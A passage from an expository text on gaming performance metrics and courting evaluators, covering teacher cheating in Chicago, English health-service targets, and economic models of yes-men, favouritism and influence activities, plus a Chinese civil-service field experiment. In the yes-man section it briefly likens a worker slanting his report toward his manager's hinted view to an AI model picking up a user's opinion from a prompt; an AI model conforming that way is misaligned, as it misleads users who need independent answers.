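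A class where no one cheated can show strange answers or strange scores by chance. In most classes the two were almost unrelated, but among classes with the strangest answers, the share with strange scores rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt calculated how many classes would show both if the weak relationship in ordinary classes held throughout, and counted the excess as cheating. They concluded that each year, staff in 4 to 5% of classrooms cheated on at least one test.

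The true rate of cheating is probably higher, because Jacob and Levitt's method caught fewer than 60% of the classes in which they had themselves altered six answers for half the students. The method raised a false alarm only 2% of the time when they simulated a teacher who had produced the same gain honestly.

In 2002 the school system let researchers check their method for detecting forged answers by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the ordinary test. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, twice the city average, but lost 16.2 of those points on the retest. Classes with large gains but normal-looking answers had gained 20.6 points and kept all of them. Some teachers had therefore produced real learning, at least of what the test covered. The retest couldn't show whether those teachers had neglected everything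 else.

The cheating responded to incentives. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards it began holding back pupils who fell below a minimum score. Cheating then rose in low-scoring classes but not in average or better ones, where there was little reason to worry about either threshold. In a class one standard deviation below the mean, each policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. Neither policy paid teachers for scores. Staff at a school on probation could lose their jobs, but the city did not carry out that threat at any elementary school in those years. This fits Campbell's view that people may corrupt a measure even when no one's pay depends on it.

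Cheating was also more common where it was easier. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classrooms that mixed two grades, where a teacher would have had to work with two different sets of answers.

### Choosing the date that counts

People who control the timing of an event can often improve a metric without recording anything false. From 1982 the US Department of Labor used performance measures to oversee more than 620 local centres that trained disadvantaged people for work. The department wanted the training to raise their lifetime earnings, but measuring this would have required estimating what each trainee would have earned without it. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that an experiment to do so at 16 centres took seven years and by one estimate cost more than $21 million.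 So one of the important early measures was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme. Centres that did well received modestly larger budgets.

A trainee may have a job one week and none the next, so a centre that can choose the official leaving date can raise its employment rate without helping anyone. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) studied staff who reported outcomes strategically to maximise their awards. They asked whether this only affected the bookkeeping or also diverted resources, such as staff time, from productive work. They concluded that it harmed the organisation's true goal.

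Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in the job-training programme. The department set a measure, local managers learned to game it, and the department found out and rewrote it, which could lead to new gaming. Officials in Washington could not have foreseen every trick, because local managers know far better what will change their centre's numbers. Courty and Marschke conclude that a government agency should expect to keep revising its metrics, although the slow pace of correction in this programme suggests that revising them is expensive.

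Gaming is usually hidden, so counting only the cases that are caught is a poor way to measure it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke turned Goodhart's idea into a statistical test. They compared the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after the measure was used to judge performance, on the theory that a fall indicates gaming. Data from a public organisation were consistent with that theory. The test would miss gaming that inflated every centre's figure by the same amount, because the correlation would not change. A lower correlation also does not necessarily mean that the goal has suffered, as in the benign case of Majka and El-Mhamdi's model.

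According to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), the job-training measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the long-run effects of training. Centres responded to the standards, but cream skimming (enrolling the people most likely to score well) had little effect on the programme's efficiency.

Salespeople also have some control over the dates of their sales. Paul Oyer's *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998) compared manufacturers whose financial years end in different months, to separate the effect of the bonus year from the effect of the seasons. Firms tended to sell more at the end of their financial year and less at the start of the next. Annual quotas would produce this pattern if salespeople brought orders forward, but also if they worked hardest near the deadline, and company-wide sales figures cannot distinguish the two. Larkin's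 study of the software vendor gives clearer evidence of gaming because he could examine individual deals, and extra effort does not explain why salespeople accepted lower prices in the quarters when they were paid most. The orders in both studies were genuine, so this was not falsification.

### Targets in the English health service

All three kinds of gaming occurred in the English health service, along with some very large reported improvements. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each health organisation, based on about 50 targets, and managers who did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt it, so they provide a natural comparison.

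Reported performance improved under the star ratings. By March 2003, almost no patients on English waiting lists had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% before the ratings, but once the target counted towards their rating, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

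In a third of the ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. If a service records its times honestly, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after. The National Audit Office reported that nine hospitals had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records. The hospital cases ranged from junior staff following a mistaken procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation.

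Other hospitals padded their results. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and in many places patients could not book further ahead than that. Padding can be hard to distinguish from falsification. To meet a limit on how long emergency patients could wait for a bed, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

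The worst harm in Bevan and Hood's account came from neglecting care that no target covered. A large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This could have happened even if the hospital reported every new patient's waiting time accurately.

Much of this gaming came to light by chance, through inquiries into particular problems or pressure from outsiders, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. Patient surveys offer a rough independent check. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients recalled doing so. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may have preferred not to look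 for gaming, the motive Goodhart described. Soviet supervisors had gone further and sometimes encouraged factories to game their figures, because the supervisors were judged on the same figures.

A fixed target also gives good performers no reason to get better, and ambulance services tended to reach 75% and stop there. If the government had instead based each service's target on its results the year before, managers who expected to be in the same job next year would have had a reason not to do too well. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factory directors, for example, learned to beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

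### How much of the improvement was real

Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Later research partly answers this question for emergency departments. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* describes the policy in force from 2004, which required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours. The government later lowered the target to 95%.

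Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated the effects of the waiting-time target using bunching, a method that compares the unusually large number of cases just inside a limit with the smooth distribution expected without it. The policy cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, as doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, but mortality fell by 14%. In an earlier draft (2019), they reported that evidence on crowding and how ill patients were strongly suggested that the shorter waits had saved the lives.

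This result matters because deaths were not part of the four-hour target, and a hospital cannot reduce them by altering recorded waiting times. Bevan and Hood had listed a peak at four hours as a sign of gaming in emergency departments. A similar peak at eight minutes in the ambulance services pointed to altered records, whereas at least part of the emergency department peak came from doctors dealing with patients sooner. A peak shows that people are responding to a limit, but to learn whether the response did any good, a researcher needs to measure an outcome outside the target. The mortality estimate covers only emergency patients, so it would miss any harm to people whose planned operations a hospital postponed.

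The English evidence doesn't support a blanket rule against targets. Hospitals exaggerated their progress on waiting times and some patients suffered serious harm, but the four-hour target also appears to have saved lives.

### Making the measure harder to predict

One of Campbell's examples was an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more if the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, which they could do only because they knew the questions in advance. An obvious remedy is to keep the exact measure hidden from the people being evaluated.

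Bevan and Hood recommend that the government publish in advance its procedures for assessing public services, and publish the full details afterwards, but keep some of the specifics uncertain in the meantime. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed will trigger them.

Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used a similar comparison to work out when it is better to keep the location of monitoring secret than to announce it. Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and the fine is $50. If drivers do not know where the police are, speeding on any given mile carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine, an average cost of $5. Drivers who would gain only $2 from speeding on each mile will keep to the limit for the whole 100 miles. But if they would gain $8, they will speed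 everywhere. The police then do better to announce where they are, because drivers will at least slow down for those 10 miles.

A test is like the patrolled stretch of road, since it can cover only part of what pupils should learn. If the result matters a lot to pupils and learning comes easily, keeping the questions secret gets them to study the whole subject. Pupils who find learning very hard may give up on a syllabus they cannot cover, so it can be better to tell them what will be on the test. Secrecy can also backfire when the result matters little to pupils, and those in the same class will not all respond to it the same way.

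Lazear's argument holds even if people do not mind risk, whereas Ederer and colleagues' coin toss between two pay formulas works only if they do. Vagueness about what counts has another drawback in public services. Bevan and Hood point out that managers often welcomed published targets because the alternative was to pursue conflicting, half-stated objectives and be at fault whatever they did. An agency that hides too much of its measurement would put managers partly back in that position.

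Unpredictable questions do little to prevent falsification, because teachers can still change answer sheets after the test. Jacob and Levitt found no significant difference in cheating between years when Chicago reused an old test and years when it introduced a new one, so coaching pupils on leaked questions does not seem to have been much of the cheating they detected. They thought that ordinary safeguards, like those for the SAT university entrance exam, could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

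Bevan and Hood's most extreme case is Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied retrospectively, would have identified him in 1988. But they argue that if he had known about the monitoring and its thresholds, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below them. They therefore want random visits and face-to-face scrutiny alongside better audits of the data. In the 1990s the children's heart surgery unit at a Bristol hospital had very high death rates, which would not have lowered a hospital's star rating. Staff there were distressed, and a visitor might have learned of the problem from them. But a visit relies more on the inspector's own judgement, which gives the people being inspected a reason to court the inspector.

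## How workers court the person who judges them

Economists began to model influence activities, such as courting an inspector, in the 1980s. In most of their models, people court the evaluator even though she is not vain, lazy or corrupt.

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, starts from the cost of changing jobs. An employment contract rarely compensates a worker for everything his employer decides after hiring him, such as who gets the best clients or who has to move to another city. He would hardly care about these decisions if he could find an equally good job the next day. But when leaving is costly and a manager has discretion over a decision, the worker will spend working time trying to sway it.

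Milgrom and John Roberts describe the resulting "influence costs" in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990). Employees divert time and ingenuity from their work, and firms make bad decisions because employees distort or hold back what they know. Firms also adopt rules to discourage influence, and these rules would be inefficient if nobody attempted it.

A manager often cannot credibly promise to ignore workers who lobby her, though Milgrom and Roberts assume that she ignores them whenever she can. Suppose she announces that she will promote whoever produces the most this year. By the end of the year the firm already has the output, so it does best to promote the person whose training and credentials suit the new job. Workers foresee this and spend part of the year working on their credentials. She also needs information, and the people who know most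 about a decision are often the ones it affects. The US Congress, for example, relies on the military for information about military spending. It knows that career ambitions and rivalry between the services influence the requests, but it cannot separate these from real concerns about security.

A standard model of contests gives a rough idea of how much effort people might waste. Two equally good workers want a promotion worth $G$ dollars more to them than their present jobs. They spend effort worth $x$ and $y$ on impressing the manager, and the first wins with probability $x/(x+y)$. He adds effort until another dollar of it brings only a dollar of expected gain:

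$$\frac{G\,y}{(x+y)^2} = 1.$$

The other worker does the same, so $x = y = G/4$. If the promotion is worth $20,000, each spends $5,000 worth of effort and has an even chance of winning, the same chance as if neither had tried. The share they waste depends on the formula for the odds, but a narrower pay gap reduces the waste under most reasonable formulas. This is one reason a firm might want to narrow the gap.

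### Rules, closed doors and narrow pay gaps

In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1988) consider three ways a firm can limit influence activities: restrict access to decision-makers, change its criteria to favour people who do productive work well, or pay people directly to spend their time as the firm wishes. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that an efficient firm adjusts access and criteria first and uses money only as a last resort.

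Milgrom recommends restricting managers' discretion over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the firm. If six equally capable clerks want the same holiday week, the firm loses almost nothing by going by seniority, and nobody gains from befriending the person who draws up the rota. The firm would lose much more by choosing a head of research that way. Milgrom and Roberts suggest in their chapter that union contracts on layoffs and job assignments may even improve efficiency, because they stop managers from deciding such things case by case.

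The chapter also describes how Japanese firms of the time consulted their employees widely without inviting much lobbying. They offered key staff lifetime employment, paid people of the same age similar wages, kept senior executives' pay relatively low and promoted largely by seniority. Employees had little to gain personally from the firm's decisions, so their advice was more likely to reflect the firm's interests.

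A firm can also discourage lobbying by restricting how money moves between its units. Some universities make each school cover its costs from its own revenue, apart from payments fixed by formula. Professors in other schools can still complain that the law school pays better, but they gain less by complaining because the university cannot easily move the money.

These remedies hurt a firm that needs the judgement or the pay differences it has given up. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in America, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which paid key staff large bonuses tied to production. Tenneco had decided to run Houston as an independent subsidiary, but one of its executives insisted on the same pay standard for everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees in other divisions envied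 Houston's pay, or that head office saw a chance to cut it. They cannot say which, so the case is only suggestive. But it does show why a firm struggles to keep a promise to leave a subsidiary alone when someone has the authority to break it.

### Why a manager gets yes-men

An employee may agree with his manager even if he isn't competing for a promotion and she doesn't particularly like agreement. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this to the firm's need to motivate its workers. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A manager wants to know a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can estimate it, and the harder he works, the more precise his estimate. She has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will learn the true number, she can only judge his work by comparing the two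 estimates, so she pays him more when his is closer to hers.

Let the true number be $x$. The worker's signal $s$ and the manager's signal $m$ are each $x$ plus noise. For simplicity, suppose that the noise terms are independent with a variance of 1, and that nobody has any prior information about $x$. If the worker reports $s$, the average squared gap between his report and $m$ is 2. If he works harder and halves the variance of his noise, the gap falls to 1.5 and his pay rises. He also has no reason to lie, because all he knows about the manager's signal is that it is centred on the truth, so his best guess of $m$ is his best guess of $x$.

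This changes once he gets a hint of her view. She may accidentally reveal something in a meeting, much as the user of an AI model may state an opinion in the prompt. Let the hint $n$ be $m$ plus noise, where the noise again has a variance of 1. The worker now has two pieces of evidence, and how he should weigh them depends on what he is trying to guess.

As evidence about the truth, $s$ has an error variance of 1. The hint has an error variance of 2, because it contains the manager's error as well as its own noise. The best estimate weights each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance, so $s$ counts twice as much:

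$$\text{best estimate of the truth} = \tfrac23 s + \tfrac13 n.$$

As evidence about the manager's signal, the hint has an error variance of 1. The worker's own signal now has a variance of 2, because it differs from $m$ by his error and hers. The weights swap:

$$\text{best estimate of the manager's signal} = \tfrac13 s + \tfrac23 n.$$

Suppose an engineer's analysis gives an estimate of 6 months for a project, and a remark by his manager suggests she expects 9. His honest estimate is 7 months, but he would gain most by reporting 8.

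| What the worker reports | Average squared error about the truth | Average squared gap from the manager's signal |
|---|---|---|
| His own signal, $s$ | 1 | 2 |
| His best estimate of the truth | 0.67 | 1 |
| His best guess of the manager's signal | 1 | 0.67 |

The report that pays him best is no more accurate than his own signal alone, even though it uses more information. The manager loses more than this suggests, because the hint gives her no new information. Her own signal, $m$, has an average squared error of 1. If he simply told her $s$, she could average it with $m$ and cut the error to 0.5. If he instead reports his best guess of her view, and she knows exactly how he arrives at it, she can subtract her own opinion but not the noise in the hint. She can then reduce the error only to 0.83, so two thirds of the value of his analysis is lost. If she doesn't realise what he is doing,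 she will also be more confident than she should be, because his reports are much closer to her view than independent estimates would be.

Even a worker who knew the truth exactly would report a number halfway between the truth and the hint, because he is also paid for predicting his evaluator's mistakes.

The hint also changes what he works on. Halving the noise variance in his own analysis reduces the gap that determines his pay from 0.67 to 0.60. Halving the noise variance in the hint, by studying his manager more closely, reduces the gap from 0.67 to 0.40, a drop four times as large. Hanson notes that the manager could compare several workers' estimates with one another, which would give each worker a similar reason to find out what the others think.

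Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort so that its workers have a reason to be honest. He also expects firms to make more decisions centrally than they would if workers did not conform. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes that a firm has to choose between effort and honesty, and describes contracts that secure both. In the engineer's case, the manager could ask him for his own estimate and his impression of hers, combine the two herself with the weights above, and pay him according to how close the result came to her signal. He would lose nothing by reporting both numbers truthfully. But this simple fix still rewards him for studying her, and it requires him to tell his boss that he thinks she is wrong.

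In this model, a manager should hide her opinion until the worker has finished, or even hide who will do the evaluating, as researchers later tried in the Chinese civil service. Hanson objects that managers with yes-men around them usually make their opinions plain. He suggests that they want to display dominance, or that they benefit from agreement because their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. These are conjectures, but they identify a real gap in the model, which assumes that the manager wants only the truth.

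Competition for promotion can also make employees lean too far toward their supervisor's preconceptions. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find that this happens when those preconceptions are strong and little evidence arrives later. This fits the engineer's case, where the manager could check him only against her own view.

### Effort that fools nobody

A manager who understood how her yes-man slanted what he told her could partly correct for it. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999, written in 1982) shows that people may keep working hard to impress an evaluator even when the evaluator corrects for it perfectly.

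In his model nobody knows how talented a manager is, including the manager himself. His output is

$$y = \eta + a + \varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is his talent, $a$ his effort and $\varepsilon$ luck. He gets no bonus, but employers set his next wage according to how talented they think he is. They can't see his effort, so they work out how much effort someone in his position would make, $a^*$, and subtract it from his output. If $m_1$ is their first estimate of his talent, $h_1$ its precision (the inverse of its variance) and $h_\varepsilon$ the precision of a year's output as a sign of talent, their new estimate is

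$$\frac{h_1 m_1 + h_\varepsilon\,(y-a^*)}{h_1+h_\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the two precisions are equal, effort costs him $\tfrac12a^2$, and only one more year's wage is at stake. Each extra unit of output then raises that wage by half a unit, so he chooses $a = 0.5$. Employers expect this and subtract 0.5 from his output, so on average their opinion of him does not change. If he alone stopped trying, he would save the 0.125 that his effort costs him, but employers would still subtract 0.5 and his wage would fall by 0.25. Holmstrom compares his position to a rat race. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole named this kind of model "signal jamming".

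Whether the effort is wasted depends on whether it also produces something useful. In Holmstrom's main model it produces output, and a manager with no concern for his career would make no effort. Holmstrom was testing Eugene Fama's claim that reputation alone can make managers work efficiently, and found it true only under narrow conditions. Holmstrom's example of pure waste is a school where studying for grades teaches nothing useful and only signals ability. Students work hard there anyway, because an employer would read a poor grade as a lack of talent. Staying late at the office to be seen is wasteful in the same way if no work gets done.

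The pressure is greatest when the evaluator knows least about the worker. If the precisions start out equal and talent never changes, an extra unit of output moves the estimate of talent by half a unit in the first year, but by only an eleventh of a unit in the tenth. New employees therefore have the most reason to try to impress their employers. If talent drifts over time, employers never finish learning about it and the pressure doesn't disappear. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in this part of the original paper and finds that the results are qualitatively the same.

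### Supervisors with favourites

Unlike the evaluators discussed so far, the supervisor in *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996) likes some subordinates and dislikes others. Her report on a worker's performance affects his pay. The firm has its own imperfect information about him, and it fines her when her report is far from what that information indicates.

Let $\eta$ now stand for how much she values a dollar in the worker's pocket, which is negative if she dislikes him. Let $\tau$ be the amount his pay rises for each point in her report, and $\lambda$ the severity of the fine. If she adds a bias of $b$ points, she gains $\eta\tau b$ from seeing him better paid and expects to lose an extra $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$ in fines. The best bias for her is

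$$b = \frac{\eta\,\tau}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose she values his dollar at ten cents, each point is worth $500 to him, and $\lambda$ is 100. She adds half a point, which gives him an extra $250. If the firm doubles the reward to $1,000 a point to make him work harder, she adds a whole point and he gets an extra $1,000. Stronger incentives therefore make the rating less accurate. Prendergast and Topel cite a study of the US Navy in which supervisors distorted their ratings to get the results they wanted.

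When favouritism is harmful, the firm in this model responds with weaker incentives and bureaucratic rules. It gives a supervisor's opinion less weight than it deserves as evidence, and gives more weight to things she can't distort, such as seniority. If workers do not mind risk, the firm stops using her report to set pay at all, but still uses it to assign jobs. To an outsider, the firm may seem not to care about performance.

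Heavier fines would also reduce bias, but they give the supervisor a reason to guess what the firm has seen, because the firm can only check her report against its own observations. Suppose a worker seems to do 10 points better than she expected, and differences in talent and errors in her observation are equally large. On average, half of the surprise is her own error, which the firm will not have seen, so she reports only 5 points above her expectation. She likewise rates weak workers higher than they looked to her, and everyone's ratings bunch toward the middle. This is the engineer's problem one level up, and Prendergast and Topel (1993) gave the creation of yes-men as a reason not to rely on close monitoring of supervisors.

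In their model, supervisors enjoy having power over their subordinates' pay, so a firm could let them have it and pay them less in return. If the firm can charge the right price for this power, and favouritism does no harm except to make workers' pay riskier, the firm sets the same incentives as it would without favouritism. If favouritism also puts people in the wrong jobs, the firm makes incentives stronger than that. Rules and weak incentives make sense again when something prevents the bargain, for example when supervisors dislike risk. Few firms probably sell the right to have favourites openly, so the case where favouritism is harmful seems more relevant.

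The worker in Prendergast and Topel's model cannot do anything to become a favourite, but in Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (2016) he can try to by misstating his opinion. The manager and the worker each state an opinion on some issue, and on average she likes him more the closer his is to hers. He therefore states an opinion somewhere between his real one and hers. He moves it closer to hers when her rating affects his pay more and when the firm punishes favouritism less. If she has no favourites, he states his real opinion.

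In this model, the worker and the manager can agree about an issue unrelated to the job. The worker conforms because the manager likes people who agree with her, whereas the yes-man conforms because his manager uses his answer to check his work. The worker also puts in less effort, but this follows from an assumption that ingratiation and effort each make the other more tiring, so it is not evidence that flatterers are lazy.

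### Four acts, and how they differ from bribery

These models cover several kinds of behaviour, which call for different remedies. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos cite a 1964 classification by the psychologist Edward Jones, who divided ingratiation into conforming to someone's opinions, presenting oneself attractively and flattering the other person. Four acts are worth distinguishing when somebody evaluates the work.

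A worker conforms in opinion when he shifts his stated view toward the evaluator's. He can do this only if he has some idea of what she thinks, so hiding her view from him prevents it. Hiding her view does not prevent flattery, because he can praise her or her work without knowing what she thinks about the task. Flattery contains no information about the task, so an evaluator who cared only about accuracy would ignore it. It works when she rewards people for making her feel good.

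Other workers shift effort toward what the evaluator sees or cares about. The salesman whose store manager prized good service neglected sales to provide it, and the candidate who polishes his credentials does the same kind of thing. Unlike the other acts, this changes the work itself. The salesman's customers do get better service, but whatever else he would have done with that time is lost.

Finally, a worker can withhold or slant information. Holmstrom shows why a manager might keep quiet about a good investment. Suppose employers think there is a 50% chance that he is talented, and that a project succeeds 90% of the time under a talented manager and 30% of the time under anyone else. Success would raise their estimate that he is talented to 75%, and failure would lower it to 12.5%. Weighted by the chances of success and failure, the two estimates average 50%. If his pay rises in proportion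 to the estimate, the project makes his pay riskier without raising it on average, however profitable it is for the firm. Since nobody can prove that he found a good investment, he will say he found none if he dislikes risk.

An adviser can slant his advice even when he and the decision-maker want nearly the same thing. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best but ignores what she would gain by rejecting them all. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to her, he favors the project that looks better to her, sometimes even when another project would be better for both of them.

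Unlike bribery, the four acts do not require the evaluator to take anything in return for a favourable decision. Milgrom and Roberts note that a bribe only moves money from one person to another, so the economic damage comes from what it buys, such as a contract for an inefficient supplier, and from the loss of trust. They treat bribery as a failing of the decision-maker, which a firm can reduce by appointing honest people and giving them a stake in its performance, but influence costs remain even when the decision-maker is honest and intelligent.

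In collusion, the supervisor and the worker act together against the owner. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in 1986, that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and the information passed up the hierarchy. A supervisor who colludes may know that the worker has done badly and hide it from the owner. The engineer's manager is in the opposite position, since she wants to know what he has found and he is hiding it from her. An owner who suspects collusion has to check up on the supervisor, but if the supervisor is honest and her staff are courting her, the owner has to change what they know about her views or what they stand to gain from her decisions.

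## Field and laboratory evidence on courting evaluators

For about thirty years, economists had many models of influence activity but little evidence beyond anecdotes and case studies. Workers who court a supervisor tend to hide it because other people disapprove. A colleague who sees someone making tea for the boss cannot tell whether that person wants a better rating or is just friendly. To find out whether courting harms the work, a researcher has to compare similar workers who have different incentives to court. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) addressed these problems with a large experiment in the Chinese civil service, reported in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*.

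### Two supervisors, one of whom counts

The experiment took place in a national programme that hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year to work in rural townships as clerks, primary school teachers and nurses. Each graduate has a two-year contract and works under two leaders of equal rank, one from the Communist Party and one from the administration. Both assign tasks, but only one evaluates the graduate, and his opinion helps decide who gets a permanent job. Graduates normally know from the start which leader will evaluate them. The researchers give examples of how graduates can please him, from working hard on projects he started to picking up his children from school.

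In 2017 two provincial governments let the researchers choose the evaluator at random for all 3,785 graduates they employed under the programme. The researchers told two thirds of the graduates which of their two supervisors would evaluate them, and told the rest that a draw at the end of the year would decide. They did not tell the supervisors in either group. Nine months later they asked both supervisors to rate each graduate from 1 to 7, though only the evaluator's rating would count. They also collected anonymous ratings from up to five colleagues in the same office.

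Hard work should impress both supervisors, and a generous supervisor is no more likely than a strict one to be the evaluator. So if graduates treated their two supervisors alike, the two ratings should be equal on average. When graduates knew who the evaluator was, the evaluator rated them 0.31 points higher than the other supervisor did, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations. When they did not know, the gap was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

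The gap does not seem to come from evaluators learning of their role and then paying more attention to the graduate or feeling responsible for her career. About two thirds of the supervisors in the first group did not know whether they were the evaluator until they had finished their ratings, and the gap was almost the same among them. Evaluators also did not report assigning more tasks or knowing the graduate's work better.

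Plain favouritism does not explain it either. Graduates from the same county as their evaluator got a rating 0.19 points higher from him, but only if they knew he was the evaluator. A supervisor who favoured people from his own county would have rated them higher whether or not they knew. Sharing a home county seems to have mattered because it made him easier to court.

The reward for courting the evaluator was fairly small. Each extra point in the evaluator's rating was associated with a chance of a permanent job about 7 percentage points higher, while the other supervisor's rating did not predict who got one. At that rate, a 0.31-point advantage corresponded to an increase of about 2 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 45% among graduates.

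### Useful work and personal favours

de Janvry and colleagues distinguish productive influence, such as working harder on the evaluator's tasks, from non-productive influence, such as flattery and personal favours. They found direct evidence only for the first. Graduates who knew their evaluator said that he had assigned a share of their tasks 3 percentage points larger than they would have said if he had not been the evaluator. They were 7 points more likely to say that their most important task came from him, and they reported improving more in the areas he cared about. None of this happened when the evaluator's identity was secret.

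These answers come from the graduates themselves, and the evidence is weaker than for the gap in ratings. Each of the three differences is statistically significant on its own, but when they are tested together, differences this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Supervisors reported no difference in the tasks they assigned, so the graduates probably changed what they noticed and prioritized.

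The evidence on personal favours is indirect. About 15% of graduates named their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job. Hiding the evaluator's identity reduced this share by 3 percentage points but did not change the share who named their relationship with colleagues. Graduates who did not know their evaluator were also slightly more likely to believe that hard work was rewarded. These results fit a fall in flattery and favours, but they could also mean that having two possible evaluators made graduates worry less about either one.

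The researchers' model shows why this matters. A graduate divides a fixed amount of time $T$ between common work $X$, which both supervisors see, tasks $x_j$ for supervisor $j$, and favours $u_j$ for him. His rating of her is

$$Y_j = \alpha X + x_j + u_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight he gives to common work. Tasks and favours raise his rating equally, so the gap between the two supervisors cannot reveal which of them caused it. The organisation, however, benefits only from the work:

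$$P = X + x_1 + x_2 = T - u_1 - u_2.$$

In this model, the organisation loses the time a graduate spends on favours, but it loses nothing if she neglects common work to do more work for her evaluator. A real township may well value common work more than one leader's pet project, but the experiment did not measure how much more.

### What happened when the evaluator was secret

If a graduate does not know who will evaluate her, an hour spent on one supervisor is only half as likely to help her evaluation, while an hour of common work helps as much as before. The model therefore predicts that hiding the evaluator's identity will shift effort toward common work. The researchers had no single objective measure of performance, so they used several partial ones.

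| Measure | Average for all graduates | Change when the evaluator was secret |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | 5.23 | +0.22 |
| Colleagues who would recommend a permanent job | 87% | +3.5 points |
| Rating by the supervisor who was not the evaluator (1 to 7) | 5.11 | +0.22 |
| Rating by the evaluator (1 to 7) | 5.19 | +0.05, indistinguishable from zero |
| Monthly pay | 2,104 yuan | +49 yuan |

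Colleagues' ratings improved by about as much as the difference in ratings between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Graduates had little reason to court their colleagues, because the provincial governments had told them that only the evaluator's opinion would count.

Pay is a useful check because it does not depend on anyone's impression of the graduate. The basic wage is fixed, so the increase must have come from bonuses, such as those for attendance and overtime. Nurses, whose bonuses depend mainly on night shifts, earned 116 yuan more a month, equivalent to nearly six extra shifts. But there were only 193 nurses, and the margin of error on the 116 yuan just includes zero.

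The evaluators were about equally satisfied whether or not the graduates knew who would evaluate them. Graduates who could aim their efforts at one supervisor neglected work that everyone else valued, and on average their evaluations were no better than those of graduates who had to satisfy both supervisors.

About a quarter of the graduates left the sample before the end, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, and the comparisons of supervisors' ratings cover only about half of the original 3,785. The losses were similar in both groups. The main results on ratings held when the researchers adjusted for these losses, but the estimates for pay became less precise.

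Secrecy requires at least two plausible evaluators. de Janvry and colleagues warn that it might not help if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organisation can commit to using him. Secrecy also does nothing about tastes that the possible evaluators share. If staying late impresses both supervisors, graduates will stay late whichever of them decides.

### Agreeing about reggae

Courting that is unrelated to the work is easier to isolate in a laboratory. In *Ingratiation*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014) asked 500 students in Lyon to rate a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and the legalisation of illegal immigrants from 1 to 100. The students then played in groups of four, each with one manager and three workers. The workers answered two general knowledge questions, and the manager awarded 10 points to one of them and 5 to each of the others. The manager earned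 the same whomever she chose, and the groups changed every round so that nobody could build a relationship.

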